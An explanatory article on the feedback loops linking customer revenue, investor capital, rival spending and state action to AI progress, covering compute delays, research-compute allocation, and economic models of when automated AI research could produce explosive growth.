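# How capital, competition and state spending feed back into AI progress

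## The four feedback loops and the terms needed to follow them

In a feedback loop between investment and artificial intelligence (AI), spending on AI systems makes them more capable, which brings in more money to spend on the next ones. The money mostly buys computing power and researchers' work. More capable systems lead to further funding in four ways. Customers pay for better systems, investors supply capital because they expect later profits, rival companies raise their spending to keep up, and governments act because they fear their country will fall behind.

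Sarah Friar (2026), chief financial officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes its growth as a cycle in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Computing power supports research, research yields stronger models, stronger models attract users, and revenue from those users pays for more computing power. "The cycle compounds," she wrote. Her account covers only money from customers, but for most of the industry's short history, most of the money has come from other sources.

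### From money to capability

In all four loops, frontier laboratories turn money into AI capability. These are the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their largest purchase is compute, the computing work needed to train, test or run AI systems. Engineers often count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on numbers with a decimal point. A machine that performs a quadrillion of these each second performs about 86 quintillion in a day. Companies also state their compute in gigawatts of electrical power, because a data centre's power supply limits how many chips it can run.

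Researchers add to capability by finding methods that need less compute. These methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, offers a scale for measuring how much capability the money has bought. It combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Because the index summarises test results, a model can gain points without becoming more useful to the people who pay for it, which matters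 when relating the index to revenue.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. A company that pays $10 billion for chips it will use for five years has $10 billion of capex in the year of purchase, though its accounts may spread the cost at $2 billion a year. Salaries and electricity bills are not capex, and short rentals usually aren't either. OpenAI prefers "partnering rather than owning", in Friar's words, so much of the capex behind its models appears in other companies' accounts.

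### Who supplies the money and the machines

Those other companies are largely hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which own very large cloud data centres. They buy chips from makers such as Nvidia and AMD, and some design their own. Shareholders and lenders fund both the laboratories and the hyperscalers. In October 2026, according to the news report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, Meta was seeking to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX had agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. States buy AI systems, pay for national programmes, control chip exports and decide where anyone may build a data centre.

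One company often fills several of these roles. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reported from the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO, its first sale of shares to the public) that these two companies and Microsoft also sell Anthropic compute, resell its Claude models and compete with it. Part of the money Google invests in Anthropic may therefore return to Google as payment for compute. The four routes overlap in the accounts, even though they are distinct reasons for spending.

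### One better coding system, four routes back to money

Suppose a laboratory releases a coding system that can do work its predecessor couldn't, in an afternoon and with few errors. Each route turns this advance into money at a different speed and through different people. The times in the table are rough.

| Route | Who decides | What moves them | How soon money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Managers and individual users | Work the system does for them now | Weeks or months |
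| Investors | Funds, share buyers, lenders | Profits they expect years ahead | Prices within days, new capital at the next share sale or loan |
| Rivals | Executives of competing companies | The position they could lose | Staff within days, data centres over years |
| Governments | Ministers, legislators, regulators | Security, industry, voters' objections | Usually months or years, sometimes abruptly |

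**Customers.** A software firm that pays by use can give the new system more work on the day of its release, and the laboratory's revenue rises the same month. Part of that revenue covers the cost of running the system, and the rest can pay for research and more compute. Wider adoption takes longer because firms have to rearrange work, retrain staff and learn where the system fails. In *The AI Investment Cycle*, a paper for the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, Goswami (2026) regards this slow adoption as the binding constraint on the whole investment boom.

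Anthropic's recent history resembles the imagined case. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) put the company's share of business use at 32 percent and OpenAI's at 25 percent, down from 50 percent in 2023. It attributed the shift to two Claude releases that were strong at coding. That is the outlet's explanation, and no one ran an experiment to test it. Later accounts are at least consistent with it. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double its revenue for all of 2025, and Hindustan Times traced much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work.

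Companies that grow this fast tend to quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, usually one month's revenue times twelve. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's May 2026 run rate at $47 billion, or about $3.9 billion in one month if calculated the usual way. Anthropic booked $4.59 billion in revenue in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Both numbers can be right, but comparing one company's run rate with another's booked revenue is misleading. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* adds that standard US accounting rules do not define run rate, and that some companies scale up recent orders instead of recent revenue.

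**Investors.** If the coding system leads investors to expect that the laboratory will earn more in 2030, they will pay more for its shares today, before the software firm's payments arrive. The laboratory gets more money for chips when it sells new shares at the higher price. Selling a twentieth of the laboratory raises about $5 billion if it is worth $100 billion, and about $10 billion if it is worth $200 billion.

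Expectations can also fall within days. In October 2026 some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion in a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances at an investor event. Cunningham and colleagues observe that investors' expectations finance laboratories' budgets more than current revenue does, so a lot of money is at stake on this route. Anthropic may be starting to depart from that pattern. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, with positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic has also signed about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, and its current revenue does not cover them.

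**Rivals.** The coding system alarms other laboratories, which respond by spending money on their own systems, so the money does not go to the laboratory that made the advance. The quickest response is to reassign existing staff, which requires little new money. When Google's Gemini 3 impressed users in late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and moved staff to improving ChatGPT, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. To do this, he paused work on advertising and shopping tools that were meant to bring in revenue.

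Larger responses involve investment in chips and data centres. Goswami argues that a big technology company does better to invest regardless of what its competitors do, since it could lose its market by falling behind but would lose only money by overspending. Competition therefore increases spending across the field, but it can reduce the resources available to the laboratory that started the race, because competitors win over its customers and bid up researchers' salaries and chip prices.

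**Governments.** Officials may see the same coding system as a tool for finding weaknesses in their own software or an adversary's. They might buy it, subsidise a domestic competitor or speed up permits for power plants, or they might restrict it instead. US export controls reduce the supply of advanced chips to part of the world, and Goswami expects the affected countries to respond by funding national programmes. Local politics also matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by The Economist of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Of the routes, this one has the least predictable effect, in both size and direction.

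### Reinforcing loops, balancing loops and elasticity

In a reinforcing loop, an increase in one quantity leads, through a chain of effects, to a further increase in the same quantity. In a balancing loop, the chain of effects limits the original increase. A loop is reinforcing if the number of links where more of one thing means less of the next is zero or even, and balancing if that number is odd.

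In its simplest form, the customers' route has no negative link. More compute produces better systems, which bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. But more data centres also use more electricity, which pushes up its price and makes AI services more expensive. The next link is negative, because higher prices deter some customers, and revenue and construction then fall back somewhat. Investors create another balancing loop. As spending rises further above revenue, some of them lose confidence and withhold capital. The sell-off in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 followed this pattern.

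A reinforcing loop can magnify a fall as well as a rise. Lower valuations, for example, lead to less capital, fewer chips, slower progress and lower valuations again. Goswami argues that the main weakness of the present boom is a mismatch between two reinforcing loops. One depends on investors' confidence and can run for a time without revenue, while the other depends on organisations adopting AI and paying for it. If confidence fails before adoption has caught up, little remains to support the spending. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a diagram that Goswami drew up with some help from generative AI tools, which shows the directions of effects without measuring their strengths.

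Elasticities measure the strength of each link in a feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another, with other inputs held fixed. If 10 percent more compute alone raised a laboratory's revenue by 5 percent, the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute would be about 0.5. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one low elasticity is enough to weaken the loop.

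Capability doesn't fit this definition well, since a one percent rise in an index score has no obvious meaning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat each added ECI point as multiplying capability by the same factor, about 2.7. This choice is a convention that affects the size of the individual elasticities into and out of capability, but not their product around the loop.

### AI systems doing AI research

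The laboratory's own researchers also use the imagined coding system. If it helps them find better training methods, algorithmic efficiency rises, the next system is more capable, and that system helps them more. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop and expect loops through the wider economy to be slower. The core loop requires no decisions by customers, investors or ministers.

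One kind of loop can speed up without the other. AI systems might become very good at a narrow set of tasks that a computer can check quickly, such as optimising training code, without becoming much better at the broader work customers pay for. Research would then speed up while revenue lagged. Revenue and compute could also grow quickly while human researchers still supplied nearly all the ideas.

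The loops are also connected, because AI systems that do research run on chips that somebody has to buy. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal use of coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. AI can also reduce a company's expenses. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of serving the company's models by 20 percent. Such a saving can make models more capable only indirectly, by freeing money and chips for other work.

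*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both channels, a technological one across fields of research and an economic one in which higher output finances further research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two channels together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research, the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. A research loop too weak to cause explosive growth alone might therefore cause it with enough funding. Anthropic's investors are already funding some version of that prospect. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed.

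### Why a shared trend settles little

According to Friar, OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Its run-rate revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion over the same years. Both roughly tripled each year while the models improved, which makes it hard to measure how much each affected the others.

One percent more compute went with about one percent more revenue at OpenAI, but the figures don't show which, if either, drove the other. The ratio is not an elasticity in either direction, because OpenAI's staff, models, prices and range of products all changed in the same years.

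At least three explanations fit these figures. More compute may have let OpenAI build better models and serve more people, which raised revenue. Higher revenue may have paid for more compute. Or investors who were convinced early on that AI would be valuable may have financed the chips, researchers and sales staff, which raised both compute and revenue. Friar favours the first explanation and believes that more compute would have brought faster adoption. She may be right, but three annual figures are too few to test the claim, and a company raising money for compute has reason to make it.

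Whether compute or revenue grows first is limited evidence of which one drives the other. OpenAI plans infrastructure years before it needs it, so the compute that arrives this year reflects revenue that executives forecast some time ago. If they forecast correctly, compute will grow before revenue even where the expected revenue was the reason for buying the compute.

Anthropic's accounts show a looser connection. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was nearly fifteen times that of a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were four times as high. The two companies can't be compared exactly, because costs in dollars and capacity in gigawatts are different measures. Still, a gap that wide suggests model quality, prices or how the company uses its chips can raise revenue substantially without a matching rise in compute. Separating the causes requires cases in which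 an outside event changed one quantity and at first left the others alone, such as an export ban that cut a laboratory's supply of chips or a local vote that stopped a data centre.

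## How the strength of a feedback loop is calculated

A feedback loop can speed up AI progress without outside help only if what it adds is large compared with what has already accumulated. Economists call the accumulated amount a stock and the additions over a given period a flow. A laboratory's algorithmic efficiency is a stock, and the improvements its researchers make this month are a flow. Once efficiency has doubled, the monthly improvements must also double to keep the percentage growth rate the same.

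### Loop gain and the three regimes

Cunningham and colleagues begin with the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model, in which the speed of technological improvement depends on researchers' labour and the existing level of technology. Existing technology can speed up progress by supplying tools, or slow it down because researchers have already found the easy improvements. When AI systems join in the research, algorithmic efficiency also affects its own improvement through the core feedback loop, by changing how capable those systems are.

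The gain of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. As a made-up example, suppose 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent more capability raises the pace of improvement by 0.8 percent. The loop gain is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. If efficiency also affects the pace of improvement directly, with an elasticity of 0.3, the total gain is 0.7. The two gains add because a rise in efficiency acts through both paths at once. A balancing loop has a negative gain, which lowers the total.

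If the total is 0.7, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the monthly improvement by only 0.7 percent, so percentage growth slows. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three regimes, all with outside inputs such as human labour held fixed. The doubling times below follow from their condition if the total stays constant and the first doubling takes a year.

| Total | Growth rate as efficiency rises | First three doublings |
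|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (below one) | Falls, and progress fizzles out | 1, 1.23 and 1.52 years |
| 1 | Stays constant, which gives exponential growth | 1, 1 and 1 years |
| 1.2 (above one) | Rises, which is self-sustaining acceleration | 1, 0.87 and 0.76 years |

With a total of 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into about 7.7 years. The quantity in the model becomes infinite at that point, which mathematicians call a singularity. With a total of 1.01, the singularity arrives after about 145 years. Knowing only that the total exceeds one is therefore of little use for predicting when it will occur.

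The literature often expresses the threshold in terms of r, but the letter has two meanings. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses r for the total just described. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses it for the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Suppose the pace of improvement has an elasticity of 0.6 to research effort and 0.7 to existing efficiency, and AI does all the research, so that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. Ord's r is then 0.7 + 0.6, or 1.3, and Forethought's is 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 2. Both versions cross one at the same point, but anyone who reads the 2 as a total will expect much faster acceleration than the model implies.

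### A loop below one still multiplies

Suppose an investor's money raises a laboratory's compute by 10 percent. Revenue from the added compute pays for a further 5 percent, revenue from that pays for 2.5 percent more, and so on. Each round is half the size of the last, so the total increase approaches 20 percent. The ratio of each round to the one before it is called the gain, g, which is 0.5 in this example. When g is below one, the loop multiplies the initial increase by 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g). A gain of 0.8 multiplies it by five, and a gain of 0.9 by ten. When g is one or more, the rounds don't shrink and the total grows without limit.

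The formula leaves out time. With a gain of 0.9, the first ten rounds deliver only about 65 percent of the eventual effect. If it takes two years to raise money, build a data centre, train a model and sell the result, reaching that point would take nearly two decades.

The same form of multiplier applies to growth rates. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, steady growth in algorithmic efficiency equals the growth rate of outside research effort times its elasticity, divided by one minus the total feedback strength. If human research staff grows by about 20 percent a year, with an elasticity of 0.3 and a total feedback strength of 0.7, efficiency also grows by about 20 percent a year. If better coding systems raise the total to 0.85, efficiency growth settles at about 40 percent a year.

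Progress in those years would speed up to twice its old rate. It would fade if the staff stopped growing, so the acceleration would not be self-sustaining, even though it would look that way. Likewise, faster progress in the present boom, while investors are putting in ever more money, does not show that the total is above one.

Loose use of the term "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion. In a research note, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, observes that people use it for any feedback from a model's capabilities to its improvement, for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and for improvement without any human involvement. A loop with a gain of 0.1 meets the first and weakest definition. Even a laboratory staffed entirely by AI systems can slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

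### Several stocks need a matrix

Money complicates the sum because it builds up stocks of its own. Compute accumulates as well as algorithmic efficiency, and each affects how fast the other grows. A matrix can hold all these effects, with one row for each flow and one column for each stock. Take this invented example:

| | 1% more efficiency | 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of algorithmic improvement | +0.5% | +0.4% |
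| Pace of adding compute | +0.6% | +0.3% |

When efficiency and compute feed each other, adding up the gains of the loops doesn't show whether growth will accelerate. Efficiency has a gain of 0.5 on itself and 0.6 on compute, while compute has a gain of 0.3 on itself and 0.4 on efficiency. If both stocks rise by 1 percent, both flows rise by only 0.9 percent, so percentage growth slows. Adding the loops would wrongly suggest self-sustaining acceleration, because 0.5, 0.3 and the gain of the loop through both stocks (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24) sum to 1.04.

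The 0.9 is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. For certain mixes of the two stocks, the matrix multiplies the whole mix by a single number, called an eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue determines long-run behaviour because the system drifts towards the corresponding mix, which here is equal percentage rises in efficiency and compute. This eigenvalue is compared with a threshold of one, just as the total is when there is a single stock.

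If investors become more responsive to technical progress, so that 1 percent more efficiency raises the pace of adding compute by 0.9 percent instead of 0.6, the dominant eigenvalue rises to about 1.01. The combined effects then produce self-sustaining acceleration, even though no single entry in the matrix exceeds one.

For two stocks, Cunningham and colleagues give a shortcut that avoids eigenvalues. It applies when each stock's effect on itself is below one. The system accelerates if the gain of the loop between the stocks is larger than the product of the two gaps, where each gap is one minus a stock's effect on itself. Here the gaps are 0.5 and 0.7, so the loop's gain must exceed 0.35. The original gain of 0.24 is too small, but the strengthened loop's gain of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 is just large enough.

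Forethought nevertheless adds its values of r for software, chip design and chip production. Using the sum, it roughly estimates a 90 percent chance of acceleration for all three together, compared with 50 percent for software alone. The addition is valid if progress in every field enlarges the same pool of AI labour, because each r has been divided by its field's gap. Adding raw loop gains, like those in the matrix, would not be valid.

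### The three-part condition

Cunningham and colleagues apply the eigenvalue test to a system with five stocks. These are algorithmic efficiency, training compute, data, compute for experiments, and inference compute, which here means the compute that runs AI systems as researchers. Output connects them, since it pays for the compute and the data. Output can stand for a country's GDP or for one company's revenue. With single letters in place of the paper's notation, the system has self-sustaining acceleration when

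**ab/(1 − s) + y(t + d) + ay(e + k)/(1 − s) > 1**

Each letter is an elasticity:

| Letter | What responds | To what |
|---|---|---|
| a | Capability | Algorithmic efficiency |
| b | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Capability |
| s | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Existing algorithmic efficiency |
| y | Output | Capability |
| t, d | Capability | Training compute (t), data (d) |
| e, k | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Experimental compute (e), inference compute (k) |

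The term ab/(1 − s) is the core research loop, in which better algorithms make systems more capable and those systems improve the algorithms. The term y(t + d) is the loop from output through training compute and data, in which more capable systems earn more and the earnings buy larger training runs and more data, which raise capability directly. In the remaining term, output pays for experiments and AI researchers, whose discoveries improve the algorithms and so raise capability. Dividing by 1 − s accounts for the effect of existing algorithms on further discovery. The division doubles a term if s is 0.5, and halves it if s falls to −1 because ideas have been exhausted.

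The condition assumes that s and y(t + d) are each below one. If y(t + d) alone were above one, capability would accelerate through sales and bigger training runs, even if AI contributed nothing to research. If AI systems instead improved only at narrow research tasks, y would be near zero, and the core loop would have to pass the threshold alone.

The calculation also assumes that when output rises by 1 percent, the amounts of compute and data added each year rise by 1 percent too. This is natural for an economy that invests a constant share of its income, but doubtful for a laboratory whose investors respond to expected profits, because their funding can rise by far more than revenue, or fall while revenue is still rising.

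With the same technology, the sum can fall below or above the threshold depending on how much purchases of compute and data respond to output. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the core loop contributes 0.4, the loop through training compute and data 0.3, and the loop through experiments and AI researchers 0.24. If 1 percent more output adds 1 percent to purchases, the sum is 0.94, just short of the threshold. If it adds only 0.5 percent, both economic terms halve and the sum falls to 0.67. If financiers respond with 1.5 percent, the sum rises to 1.21.

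Nobody has yet estimated every term in the condition. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the core loop and, using rough figures, find that it falls below the threshold. Including the economic terms would require five more elasticities, which they leave to future work. METR describes the core-loop calibration as "very loose" and names the effect of capability on algorithmic progress, b in the formula, as the most uncertain link.

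### The model of Davidson and colleagues

The eigenvalue condition comes from Davidson and colleagues, whose model covers any number of sectors. Research or automation in one sector can make research in another more productive. For example, better chips help software researchers run more experiments. Davidson and colleagues call these links between sectors an innovation network.

Automation strengthens both this network and the economic channel, through which output pays for research, because it replaces human workers, whose number money can't quickly increase, with AI workers. An economy can run more AI workers by reinvesting its output in chips. Without automation, diminishing returns to capital keep growth steady, but *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues) explains that with enough automation, each dollar spent on running AI models eventually returns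 more than a dollar of output, and growth becomes explosive.

The test requires only the share of income that goes to labour, the strength of diminishing returns in each field of technology, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. If AI takes over the same share everywhere, the threshold for explosive growth is 13 percent of tasks. At 8 percent, the steady growth rate of output has only doubled. The multiplier makes growth rise ever more steeply as the system nears the threshold. Automating a task in computing hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in final goods production, because hardware research has run into diminishing returns much more slowly than other fields.

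The paper's best-known simulation assumes that AI performs all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. The model, calibrated to trends in AI progress, then reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation doesn't address whether or when AI will do all software research.

### What the six-year result rests on

The calculation's most consequential assumption is that elasticities stay constant. Davidson and colleagues combine the work of humans and AI systems with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in which each task keeps a fixed weight however abundant the others become. If a research project takes equal time for thinking and for running experiments, a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights implies that thinking ten times as fast makes the research 3.2 times as fast, and thinking a hundred times as fast makes it ten times as fast. But if the experiments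 must follow the thinking and take as long as before, the research becomes only 1.8 times as fast in the first case and just under twice as fast in the second. The elasticity of research speed to thinking speed then starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.09 after the tenfold gain, so a loop whose strength began above one could be well below one by that point.

Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason. AI may rapidly improve the parts of model training that a computer can check, until the other parts limit overall progress. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, chip-level code that already uses half of a chip's potential can at best double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress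 levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while returns to spending on human labour declined much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence that the elasticity falls quickly.

A total elasticity that always stays above one doesn't necessarily produce a singularity. Ord gives the example of a capability A that increases at a rate of A times its own logarithm. Its growth rate keeps rising, so the acceleration is self-sustaining, yet A is finite at every date. The total elasticity falls towards one but always stays above it. The usual models can't produce this pattern because they raise A to a constant power, and any constant power above one leads to a singularity.

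Ord also considers the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. A singularity is impossible unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero, however large the gain from each trip. That is difficult to achieve in any loop that includes construction, because data centres take years to build. Software improvements can come round much faster, though training runs and experiments take time too. Ord accepts that models with singularities may fit well across an enormous range of capability before something stops the process. In the simulation, the years before the singularity would matter more than the singularity itself.

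The number of researchers who can usefully work at once also limits the feedback loop. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that standard models allow arbitrarily fast progress given enough researchers. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise this limit. If these tools improve as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the standard models' result holds. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but later. If they can only sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell still thinks an explosion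 is probable, but considers forecasts of its timing incomplete until someone measures how quickly these tools improve.

Even if the model has the right form, its calibration is weak. The estimates of diminishing returns come from past research, which humans did with growing budgets and growing supplies of compute. For software, Forethought considers values of r from 0.5 to 2 reasonable, a range that includes the threshold. Near the threshold, small errors have a large effect on the date. Lowering the total from 1.2 to 1.01, for example, lengthens the time from 7.7 to 145 years. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that an explosion could take many decades if the loops are only just strong enough, and they call the six-year result illustrative.

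They also examine bottlenecks, and find that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset the slowdown from tasks that only humans can do. This supports the possibility of an explosion more than its date, because the six-year simulation leaves out such bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that AI must also become more efficient. Gains in capability let AI take on more tasks, but they spread the existing compute across those tasks and supply no additional automated labour. Without gains in efficiency, the number of AI researchers stays fixed and growth can't remain exponential, let alone accelerate.

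Compute for experiments may be the hardest bottleneck to escape. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far research labour can substitute for compute, but their results were inconclusive. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the limited data suggest that software research could not set off an intelligence explosion alone if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. Nobody yet knows whether they do, but if so, even fully automated research would keep pace only as long as someone kept buying more chips.

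## How spending becomes AI capability

Money committed to compute today usually helps train a model released one to two years later. The chips first have to be made, installed in a building and supplied with electricity. A laboratory then has to choose whether to use them for research or for paying customers. These delays determine how quickly every feedback loop that depends on hardware can operate, and shortages determine how much computing the money buys.

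### From a contract to a released model

The first step is a contract for computing capacity, which Anthropic buys 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In the meantime, the supplier orders chips and memory, finishes the building and connects it to power.

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of New Carlisle, a data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts. The site has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as a unit for comparing hardware. Renting spreads the cost over time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), puts the rent at $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At that rate, an owner would recover New Carlisle's capital cost in about three years, not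 counting electricity and staff costs.

Much of what large technology companies spend in a year therefore pays for compute that arrives later. Patel made this point about the roughly $600 billion that analysts then expected four of them to spend on capex in 2026. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, that sum would buy about 19 gigawatts. All the world's AI chips needed only a little over 10 gigawatts at the start of the year, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

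Sites that already have a building and power can grow faster. Colossus 1, the data centre that Elon Musk's AI company opened in 2024, went from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025, according to Epoch AI. A laboratory can also get compute quickly by renting machines that are already running, as Anthropic now does with Colossus 1, although this doesn't increase the world's total compute.

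| Step | Rough delay |
|---|---|
| Contract for capacity to first use | 12 to 18 months |
| Building a new site and connecting it to power | One year to several |
| Adding chips to a site that already has power | About six months |
| Final training run | Weeks to a few months |
| Research spending to release | About three months |

The steps overlap, so the total delay is shorter than the sum of the individual delays. How long a training run takes depends on its size and the speed of the chips. The largest run Epoch knew of when it compiled its figures, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training, and in practice perhaps a quarter of that is useful work. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about a month if Anthropic used all of New Carlisle for it.

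To match companies' accounts to the models they released, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a three-month gap between research spending and release. They also give a plausible price range for training of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. Chips running at a quarter of peak speed would perform about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, roughly a tenth of the compute used in the Grok 4 training run.

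### How a laboratory divides its compute

Once the chips are running, customers and researchers compete for them. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool for all uses and doesn't disclose the split. According to its accounts, at most 27 percent of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers, down from 44 percent a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent went on training, research and the staff's own use of Claude.

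Research compute covers much more than the final training runs of released models. Laboratories also test ideas on small models, repeat the promising ones at larger sizes, generate synthetic training data and train models they never release. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI produced the second figure by estimating the cloud cost of training each model that OpenAI released or published between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

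Denain and Wu (2026) extend the comparison to two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong.

| Company and period | Research compute | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

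The shares are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. The shares are also measured in dollars rather than FLOP. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the money, because engineers keep chips busy during a final run, while chips often sit idle between experiments.

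Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion, because they compare only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

A laboratory can raise capability to some extent without new money by shifting compute from experiments to final training runs. If OpenAI had moved $500 million this way in 2024, it could have doubled the compute in its final runs. But it would have lost a ninth of its other research compute, and some of the discoveries that later models would have used. A laboratory can make that shift for one release, but if it keeps doing so, its algorithms will improve more slowly.

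The size of a laboratory's largest final training run is an imperfect guide to its progress. OpenAI historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT than for the one before. But GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, which expected training compute to grow again with GPT-6.

### How fast compute is growing

Training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. For frontier language models, Epoch estimates a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6. These estimates are based mostly on older models because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, laboratories have disclosed little about training compute since 2024.

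In *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, the commentator Shayne Heffernan cites Epoch's breakdown of the growth in training compute for frontier models since 2018. Each year, the number of chips per run grew by a factor of about 1.7, the length of runs by 1.5 and the speed of each chip by 1.4. Multiplied together, these give about 3.6, which is most of the growth but not all of it. Runs can't keep lengthening at this rate for long. A three-month run that grew 50% longer each year would last a full year after about three and a half years, and its designers would have to wait that full year to use what they learned from it.

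The world's supply of AI chips has grown more slowly than the largest training runs. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, reports that it has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch estimated this by fitting a trend to the computing power of chips sold each quarter. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave a lower rate of about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went on sale in volume and ChatGPT had just made AI popular. The older average includes that surge. Some of the slowdown may be a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

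If training runs grow 5 times a year and chip sales 2.5 times, the largest run's share of the world's AI compute doubles every year. This can continue for a while because frontier laboratories use only a minority of that compute, but a share of 1 percent would reach 100 percent in under seven years. To keep scaling at that pace afterwards, the industry would have to build data centres faster than it does now. Epoch AI observes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that such an acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

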